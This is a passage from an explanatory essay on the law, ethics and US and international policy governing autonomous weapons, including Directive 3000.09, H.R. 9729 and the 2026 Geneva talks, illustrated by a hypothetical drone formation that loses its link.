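The ICRC argues that the rules require human judgement about the particular circumstances of an attack. Whether a person is a civilian or a building serves the enemy depends on facts that change and that nobody can reduce entirely to numbers. However, the ICRC does not demand that a person approve every strike, and it accepts some autonomous weapons if people restrict them so tightly that a commander can judge all the possible strikes beforehand. This is also advance authorisation, but with much narrower limits.

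Advocates of *meaningful human control* often go further. The phrase entered the international debate in 2014, and governments have never agreed on a definition. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares several proposals. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort an attack quickly. The British advocacy group Article 36 wanted predictable technology, accurate information, accountability and the potential for timely intervention. By either standard, the colonel loses meaningful control at minute 20. In 2015, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed a looser definition that requires informed decisions, tested weapons and trained operators, but not the ability to intervene. The colonel could meet that standard for the whole hour.

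DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks that requiring a person to be able to intervene is too narrow and conflicts with what armed forces already do, since at least 30 countries use defensive systems with some autonomy. He proposes that control is meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes. This standard fits the colonel's planning well, but it doesn't settle how much she must still be able to shape those outcomes after launch.

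Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, takes a stricter view in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. He thinks it safest for an operator to control autonomous weapons directly and be able to intervene throughout, partly because software can absorb biases about race and gender from its training data. He also cites the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who finds no rule of humanitarian law that necessarily prevents some reliance on machines. That is hard to dispute, since armies have relied on homing weapons for decades. But a degree of reliance that is lawful in one place can be unlawful in another, so the argument is about where the limits lie.

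### How long, how widely and against whom

None of these proposals sets a maximum number of hours or square kilometres, though both affect the chance that civilians will enter the area. Suppose groups of civilians enter the colonel's corridor at random times, on average once every three hours. The chance that at least one group arrives is about 5% in ten minutes, 28% in one hour and 74% in four hours. If she doubled the corridor's length and civilians were equally likely to enter the new part, the chance for one hour would rise to 49%.

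A colonel who knows these figures can't call the families' arrival at minute 40 unforeseeable. She could approve less than an hour, narrow the corridor or close the road. The right limit depends more on civilian movement than on the weapon, so an hour may be reasonable in an empty desert but reckless beside a town.

The ICRC wants governments to allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, with further limits on duration, area and the number of engagements. It also wants a weapon to destroy or neutralise itself if a person can't supervise it and switch it off in time. Wesley and Poynton would allow autonomous weapons in populated areas, but with the strictest human review. Deveraux would leave most limits to commanders and sees a lack of communications as a possible reason to use such weapons.

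The ICRC and Deveraux differ most over targets. The ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Deveraux thinks an army could ban attacks on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, but he warns that allowing only easily distinguishable targets would limit the weapons' usefulness. In one of his scenarios, loitering munitions watch an enemy supply route and attack if they see three or more vehicles together or a bulk fuel carrier. The colonel's three cars would meet the first condition. Deveraux's rule could be lawful on a road that only the enemy army uses, but only if that stayed true for as long as the munitions were flying.

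The ICRC wants a complete ban on using autonomous weapons to attack people. Wesley and Poynton would require stronger human review for systems that select human targets. Deveraux sees no technical reason why a machine couldn't recognise a fighter by a weapon, a uniform and presence in enemy territory, and he expects machines to get better at recognising surrender.

The ICRC has the better argument here. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier can lose the ability to fight within seconds, and a civilian who steals weapons from a base is a lawful target only if the theft is meant to help the enemy. An authorisation given an hour earlier can't settle these questions. But the ICRC and Wesley and Poynton would accept much the same mission against armoured vehicles in empty country.

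The ICRC warns that complex swarms may behave in ways that people can predict only as probabilities, and concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. This conclusion seems too sweeping, because the colonel doesn't need to predict which of the twelve drones will attack a carrier, as long as she can predict what kinds of object any of them might attack and where. But the objection does apply if the drones can influence one another's identification of targets, or if a split network lets them exceed a limit on total strikes.

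### Torpedoes, mines and loitering missiles

Armed forces have long released weapons they couldn't recall. Work and Deveraux use this history to argue that autonomous weapons are less of a break with the past than they seem. The table compares several older American weapons with the formation in the corridor.

| Weapon | What it looks for | Where and for how long | Civilians at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
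| Fido, a homing torpedo, 1943 | Submarines, by sound | Near the drop point, until its battery ran down | Very few under water |
| CAPTOR, a deep-water mine holding a torpedo, 1979 | Submarines, by sound | One fixed place, for a long time | Very few, since it ignored surface ships |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile, early 1980s | Ships, by radar | The area the target could have reached during the missile's flight | Crews of merchant ships |
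| LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon, never fielded | Vehicles that match a stored list | About 160 square kilometres, during one flight | Anyone in or near a wrongly identified vehicle |
| CBU-105, the bomb with 40 munitions, used in 2003 | Armoured vehicles | About 460 by 150 metres, for seconds | People near the vehicles at that moment |
| Formation in the corridor | Armoured vehicles | A stretch of road, for one hour | Anyone who enters during the hour |

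The underwater weapons put few civilians at risk, and the bomb left very little time for circumstances to change. The closest comparison is LOCAAS, which the US military developed to find missile launchers that were hidden after firing. According to CNAS, it passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they considered the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially if the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. A data link would have reduced the risk but added cost and given the enemy something to attack. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile entered service but was never used in combat. The precedents therefore support short missions in nearly empty places better than long patrols on land.

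The law at sea is also less detailed. Quéguiner notes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that Article 57(4) requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air, though customary law certainly requires more. The longer list in Article 57 covers attacks on land targets, including attacks from the air, so the colonel can't rely on a naval mine as a full legal precedent.

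A 1907 Hague convention contains an early version of authority that expires. Governments agreed that unanchored contact mines must become harmless at most one hour after the people who laid them lose control of them, and that torpedoes must become harmless if they miss. An hour was a reasonable limit for a drifting mine, but a one-hour limit would not have saved the families, who arrived 20 minutes after the link failed.

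On land, governments first tried to control mines with fences, monitoring and limits on their active life. Most then decided this wasn't enough for mines that a person sets off and banned those in 1997, but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC sees this split as a model for banning autonomous weapons that target people while restricting the rest. The comparison is imperfect, because a mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child and stays dangerous for years. A drone could in principle do better at both, and Deveraux points out that commanders could switch off a minefield of loitering drones to let friendly or neutral traffic pass. They couldn't do this without a communications link.

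### Who answers for the deaths

Suppose a drone destroys the carrier at minute 40 and kills a family. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for such deaths. He considered three candidates and rejected each. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they can't foresee everything a learning system will do. The commander doesn't control which targets the weapon chooses. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Andreas Matthias had already described this kind of *responsibility gap* for learning machines in 2004.

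The usual reply is that the commander is responsible. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions require commanders to prevent breaches by their subordinates, and commanders can be responsible if they had enough information to foresee a breach and failed to act. But the doctrine of command responsibility assumes that a subordinate commits the breach, and a drone can't commit a crime.

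A better reply is that the colonel launched the attack, and the duties in Article 57 apply to those who plan or decide on one. Work argues that if a weapon's behaviour is uncertain, people must take responsibility for that uncertainty. The colonel would then be responsible for accepting the risk to whoever was on the road, even though she didn't choose the carrier. This is fair if she could understand the risk, much as it is fair to hold someone who digs an unfenced pit responsible for whoever falls in.

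Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against weapons whose behavior their users can't predict, and the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would remove many of those cases. Deveraux's approach would allow more of them. He doubts that engineers will always be able to explain a learning system's actions and suggests that policy may have to rely more on audits after the event. An audit that shows why a drone fired still can't make the colonel responsible for something she had no way to foresee.

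Two gaps in responsibility remain even when weapons are predictable. First, criminal liability for the most serious breaches generally requires intent or knowledge, so a careless colonel might never face trial. The same is true of an artillery officer with a bad map. Article 91 still makes the state responsible for the acts of its armed forces and liable for compensation in suitable cases. Second, responsibility can be shared among so many people that nobody seems to have much of it. A company trained the software, an officer certified it, the staff drew the corridor and the colonel chose the hour. Each may have made a small mistake that would have been harmless alone. After the strike on the school in Minab, officials and Palantir disagreed about who should have caught the outdated data.

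Deveraux proposes mandatory reports, expert investigators and a mishap database like the one the US military keeps for aviation safety. He adds that an accident need not end a commander's career. This approach is good for finding faults, since people report mistakes more readily when they don't fear punishment. It does less for families who want someone to answer for the deaths. An army could meet both needs by recording before launch who set each limit and what that person knew, and by keeping the safety inquiry separate from any disciplinary one.

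### Whether accuracy is enough

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers and someone were always held responsible for those they made. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) objects that these weapons would replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* lists the main concerns of humanitarian organisations as the loss of human agency and dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked in 2013 whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be wrong in itself, even if it saved lives overall.

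The dignity argument concerns how the decision to kill is made. A soldier can recognise the target as a person and choose to show mercy, whereas a machine only checks whether sensor readings match a description. On this view, letting a machine decide wrongs the people it targets even when the law would have allowed a soldier to kill them, so better accuracy doesn't remove the objection.

Wesley and Poynton share some of the unease and accept that machines don't understand mercy or dignity. But they warn against romanticising human killing, since soldiers also kill out of fear and anger. They don't think a deadly mistake is morally better because a person made it. Much human killing is also impersonal. An artillery crew may never see the people its shells kill, and few would say that killing this way respects dignity more than killing by drone. The argument therefore can't rest on the claim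 that every victim of ordinary warfare receives individual consideration.

The argument is most convincing when the machine's description is of a person. Software that selects anyone with a rifle and a certain uniform reduces human beings to a list of features. When it selects a carrier, the crew also die, but the description that triggers the strike is of their vehicle. Someone who objects to treating people as sensor patterns can therefore accept both the colonel's mission and the bomb that released 40 munitions in 2003, and still support a ban on machines that target people. Rejecting any death without a human decision at that moment means rejecting both the mission and the bomb.

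## What governments require and what they are negotiating

International humanitarian law largely lets a commander decide how long, how widely and against which vehicles an autonomous formation may attack. Governments can narrow that choice with their own rules. The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. It does not guarantee that a person approves every strike, though officials and commentators often say it does.

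### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in January 2023, distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, although it may track them, choose when to fire and guide itself on the final approach. An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets by itself after activation. This category includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so having a human on the loop doesn't make a weapon semi-autonomous.

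A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. US policy therefore treats a formation's machines as autonomous weapons when a commander authorises a class of targets in advance and the machines pick the individual vehicles. This definition includes the drone that Breedlove refused to call truly autonomous.

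Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* considers a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The article says it is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks in the area. Unless the software can recognise those particular tanks, it can only look for tanks of that type, and a type is not a specific target group. The definitions therefore suggest that the swarm would change from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one in flight, with no change to its software.

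The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides manually, for example through a wire. The drone that searched three woods for rocket launchers is therefore exempt, even though artillery would fire at the launchers it reported. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies all the way to the target is probably exempt too.

Everything else must allow the people in charge of it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. People can exercise this judgement when they plan and launch an attack, so the standard doesn't require a person to approve each engagement.

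The directive sets more concrete limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The glossary lists jamming, false signals and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers have to reduce, but designers don't have to reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The policy therefore accepts some risk of unintended engagements for the sake of the mission.

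### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval from senior officials. Before formal development, it needs the consent of the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they also require tests against realistic enemy countermeasures and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

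Reviewers in Washington assess a weapon and its intended uses, not each mission. They can establish that the colonel's drones usually distinguish a troop carrier from a bus, but they don't check whether families use her road at 6:40 in the morning.

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. This rule fits badly with the pace in Ukraine, where developers update drone software every two weeks. If an army judged each update too small to need a review, it could have a very different weapon after a year without any senior official reviewing it again.

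Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, jammers and similar non-lethal weapons that act on equipment, and operator-supervised weapons that engage objects, not people, to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, so a formation's own air defences could avoid the review that its attack drones need.

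In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the standard of human judgement or the duty to follow the law of war. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the U.S. Congress's defence act for 2026, requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and an estimate of how long the waiver will last. Because the notice may come after the weapon has been in combat for a month, Congress can object to a waiver but cannot block it beforehand.

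Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. It is not aware of any report that contradicts this, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. The directive only sets out how to get such weapons approved and does not prohibit them. In practice, policy often restricts autonomous weapons more than engineering does. Anduril, an American defence company, sells drones that can carry out a whole attack by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision.

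The reviews also depend on having people to do the follow-up work. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each building an AI weapon or tool for the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those ten were at an early stage or were not weapons. Even so, the directive relies on monitoring to detect when a weapon's surroundings have changed since it was tested.

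### A doctrine for AI that acts first

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg journalists read it, and NDTV carried their report in June. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from current practice, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as a human on the loop. It says the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". Retired generals had already made the argument from speed in essays, and it now appears in official doctrine, though as a forecast and not yet as an instruction.

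The same document describes relying on AI alone as a serious moral and legal dilemma that requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. It tells forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area.

When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply and the new doctrine chapter could both be accurate in June 2026, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future. The Pentagon could also keep its promise of a human in the loop later if it stopped counting ordinary strikes as "critical operational decisions". A human might then approve only the launch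 of a formation, and the machines would choose every vehicle they destroy.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines autonomous weapons by their ability to engage targets without further operator input and exempts some of them from senior review. Patriot batteries could already engage aircraft in 2003 without a person firing each shot. The directive does support the official's other claim, that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command.

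### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from careful governance to rapid adoption. The memorandum keeps the earlier language on human accountability but drops several layers of review before deployment. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive, so that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

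The deadline passed on 3 September. The Washington Post reported late that month that the Pentagon was still rewriting the directive, and no public report of a new version had appeared by early December. The 2023 text therefore appears to remain in force, although a new version could have gone unreported, as the April targeting doctrine did for about two months.

An article in Small Wars Journal predicted that the update would relax the standard for lower-risk weapons but keep "human-in-the-loop requirements" for lethal ones. The 2023 directive has no such requirements. The provisions most at risk are the two senior reviews and the rule that a weapon must stop when it can't stay within its limits.

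Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator who wrote to Hegseth about the rewrite, fears that the Pentagon will move too fast. He argues that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date after six months. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, worked on the current version as a Pentagon official. He is less worried than Gallego because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he wants Congress to put the central role of human decisions into law so that an administration couldn't change it by memorandum.

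The memorandum also requires contracts that bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. It came four months after a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force, NDTV reports. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the government argued in court that the company's ability to influence its models was a danger to security. An appeals court accepted that argument in September by two votes to one. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law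 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Anthropic's condition is stricter than the directive, which doesn't require a final human decision. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a supplier may hold the armed forces to a higher standard than their own policy sets, as well as about how reliable the models are.

### H.R. 9729 and the defence bills

Two Democrats and a Republican announced a bill in July 2026 that many people would expect to settle the matter. Don Beyer, its lead sponsor, said that no machine should ever have the power to decide on its own to kill a human being, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The wording of the bill is looser. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 9729, the Pentagon would have to:

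- identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force that involves an autonomous or AI-enabled system;
- provide for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever someone decides to use such a system to kill on purpose;
- for five years, have a commander or operator verify any target against a second source that AI alone did not generate.

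The word "or" means that oversight is enough. Wesley and Poynton point out in Small Wars Journal that this leaves room for human judgement at different points in the chain of command, including before launch. A press release from Rep. Tom Barrett's office, *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (2026), describes the requirement as "meaningful human oversight", but the bill does not use the word "meaningful".

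The verification rule is stricter because it requires a person to check "any target", not only to oversee the decision to use the system. But the check's reliability depends on the second source. An officer who had checked Maven's recommendation of the site in Minab against the main targeting database would have met the requirement without catching the mistake, because the database entry, which people had compiled, was outdated.

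The bill exempts missile defence and any other system designed to intercept, deflect or engage missiles, munitions or "other weapons" that an enemy is using against the United States or its forces. This covers a formation that shoots down incoming drones. If read broadly, it might also cover a strike on a gun firing at the formation, since the gun is also a weapon in use against US forces. That reading goes against the exemption's apparent purpose, and Congress could exclude it by limiting the exemption to weapons in flight.

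The Pentagon would also have to report within a year how much the law had prevented or delayed the use of force. That report could provide the measurements missing from the argument about speed.

H.R. 9729 went to the House Armed Services Committee on 16 July, and there is no record of any action since. It will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. According to Axios, measures of this kind are most likely to pass as part of the annual defence policy bill.

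The Senate's draft of that bill would turn the directive's standard of judgement and its reviews into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let operators supervise them, include ways to intervene or terminate, have fail-safes for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft also encourages wider use of autonomous weapons. NOTUS notes that it doesn't specify what human judgement would involve, since its requirements describe the machine and not the decision a person has to make. The House's draft did not strengthen requirements for human oversight, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

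The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not taken up its own since a procedural vote failed that month, and staff of the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Those talks were in their final stage at the start of December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. If the talks fail, both bills expire and the new Congress starts again. Jack Reed, who co-sponsored the bill that the Senate's provisions are largely based on, would then probably chair the Senate committee. Any rules that become law will also apply to the Autonomous Warfare Command.

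### What governments want from a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. Supporters of a new treaty want binding rules, and nearly 100 states pressed for them at the conference in November 2026, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told The Washington Post that weak rules would mean more civilian casualties and less accountability.

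The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its disarmament adviser, Richard Lennane, argues that global treaties change how armies fight, and cites the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines. This is a fair answer to the claim that treaties are useless, though inspectors can find mines more easily than a setting in a drone's software. Wesley and Poynton argue that limits will matter only if they come with verification and consequences for cheating.

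**The United States** opposes binding rules. One reason, given in its 2016 explanation of "appropriate" judgement, is that no single level of human control suits every weapon and setting. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, it added that autonomous functions can reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate. Trump gave a more political reason in September 2026, when he told the UN that the United States rejects any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

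**Russia** also opposes binding rules and has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Russian and Ukrainian troops already use AI-guided drones, so a ban would affect weapons Russia is fielding now.

**Israel** is the third opponent The News International names. Like Russia, it has argued that existing law is enough, and has suggested that autonomous weapons might sometimes comply with that law better than soldiers do. Wesley and Poynton make much the same argument.

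**China** has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but a very narrow one. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention at any stage, cannot be terminated once they start, strike indiscriminately, and evolve by learning in ways people don't expect. Almost no weapon an army would want to buy has all five, so China can endorse a ban without giving up the swarms its developers have shown on television.

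**Ukraine** has the most immediate practical reason to keep the option of autonomous weapons, because jamming cuts its drones' links every day and it is short of soldiers. Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. Operators still choose the targets of most Ukrainian drones, but a treaty requiring them to do so would restrict Ukraine during the war, and would not bind Russia unless it joined.

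### Geneva, September and November 2026

A group of government experts has been drafting a text under the convention. On the last day of its September session, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards, according to three people who described the closed talks to The Washington Post. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), they removed requirements that the systems operate "predictably" and "reliably", a provision on ethical considerations, and the requirement that a person verify a target identified by AI before the strike. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other countries, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to the newspaper.

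UNN's headline overstates what happened, because the text was a non-binding draft and no existing rule changed. But the deletions show what the two governments are unwilling to accept. Directive 3000.09 already requires American weapons to function as anticipated in realistic conditions, which is close in meaning to "predictably" and "reliably". Washington seems more willing to impose such a requirement on itself, where it can waive reviews or rewrite the policy, than to accept it as an obligation to other countries. The directive has never required a human check for each target, however.

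The convention's review conference followed, ending on 21 November after an all-night session. Russian objections to procedure had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. The convention's 128 members agreed that the experts should develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Human Rights Watch criticised the delay.

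The mandate is progress in one respect, because governments had discussed the subject for over ten years without agreeing to develop an instrument. But agreement still requires consensus, so the United States, Russia or Israel can insist in 2028 that the text remain voluntary or omit the safeguards deleted in September.

A larger group of states may go around the countries blocking a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on an instrument. No state has a veto there, but its resolutions are not binding. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines faced a similar deadlock in the 1990s, so they left the process under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and concluded their own treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous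 weapons made this way could have strong rules, but it would probably not bind the countries building the largest formations.

### What the rules permit once the link is cut

Suppose the colonel's twelve drones belong to the US Army and, as before, lose their link at 6:20, with 40 minutes of their authority left. At 6:40 they detect an enemy troop carrier, this time with no civilians in sight. The answers below are based on the wording of each rule or proposal and apply if the attack is otherwise lawful.

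| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | May the drones attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force | Yes, if the weapon passed both reviews or has a waiver and can stay within its limits |
| Targeting doctrine | Approved in April | It foresees such attacks but does not replace the directive |
| Presidential memorandum | Signed in June | It changes nothing until a new directive appears |
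| "A human is always in the loop" | A Pentagon statement | No, if destroying the carrier is a "critical" decision |
| H.R. 9729 | In committee | Allowed by the oversight clause, but probably not by the verification rule |
| Senate defence bill | Under negotiation | Unclear |
| Red Cross proposal | Not adopted | No, because nobody can supervise the drones or switch them off |
| Human check of targets | Deleted from the Geneva draft | No |
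| China's ban on "unacceptable" weapons | Not adopted | Yes, since the drones lack several of the five characteristics |

Under the directive, losing satellite navigation can matter more than losing the link. The colonel's authority still covers the carrier at 6:40, so the drones don't need further approval from her. But if jamming also makes their position estimates too poor to show whether they are inside the corridor, they can no longer keep to the area she set. They then have to stop or get more input from an operator, and without a link they can only stop.

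H.R. 9729 would be stricter during its first five years. The colonel could satisfy the oversight clause by planning the mission carefully, but neither she nor an operator could verify this carrier after 6:20. She might argue that she had used scouts to verify all traffic in the corridor beforehand. That argument would stretch the words "any target" and would be convincing only if she had good evidence that no other vehicles could enter.

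The Senate's text requires ways to intervene or terminate but doesn't specify whether they must work under jamming. If a design with a radio command is enough, the drones would be allowed to attack. If the army must be able to stop them throughout the mission, a radio command doesn't meet the requirement at 6:20. An expiry time might count as a way to terminate, since it works without a link, but it wouldn't let an operator intervene if something unexpected happened.

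The exemptions for defence raise a similar problem. If an enemy drone dives at the formation at 6:45, H.R. 9729 clearly lets the machines shoot it down. Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review for this kind of defence, but nobody is supervising these weapons at that moment. The definition requires a design that lets operators intervene, so the exemption might still apply if the link broke unexpectedly. An army that sent out a formation expecting to lose contact would find that harder to argue, and would be safer getting the air defences reviewed along with the attack drones.
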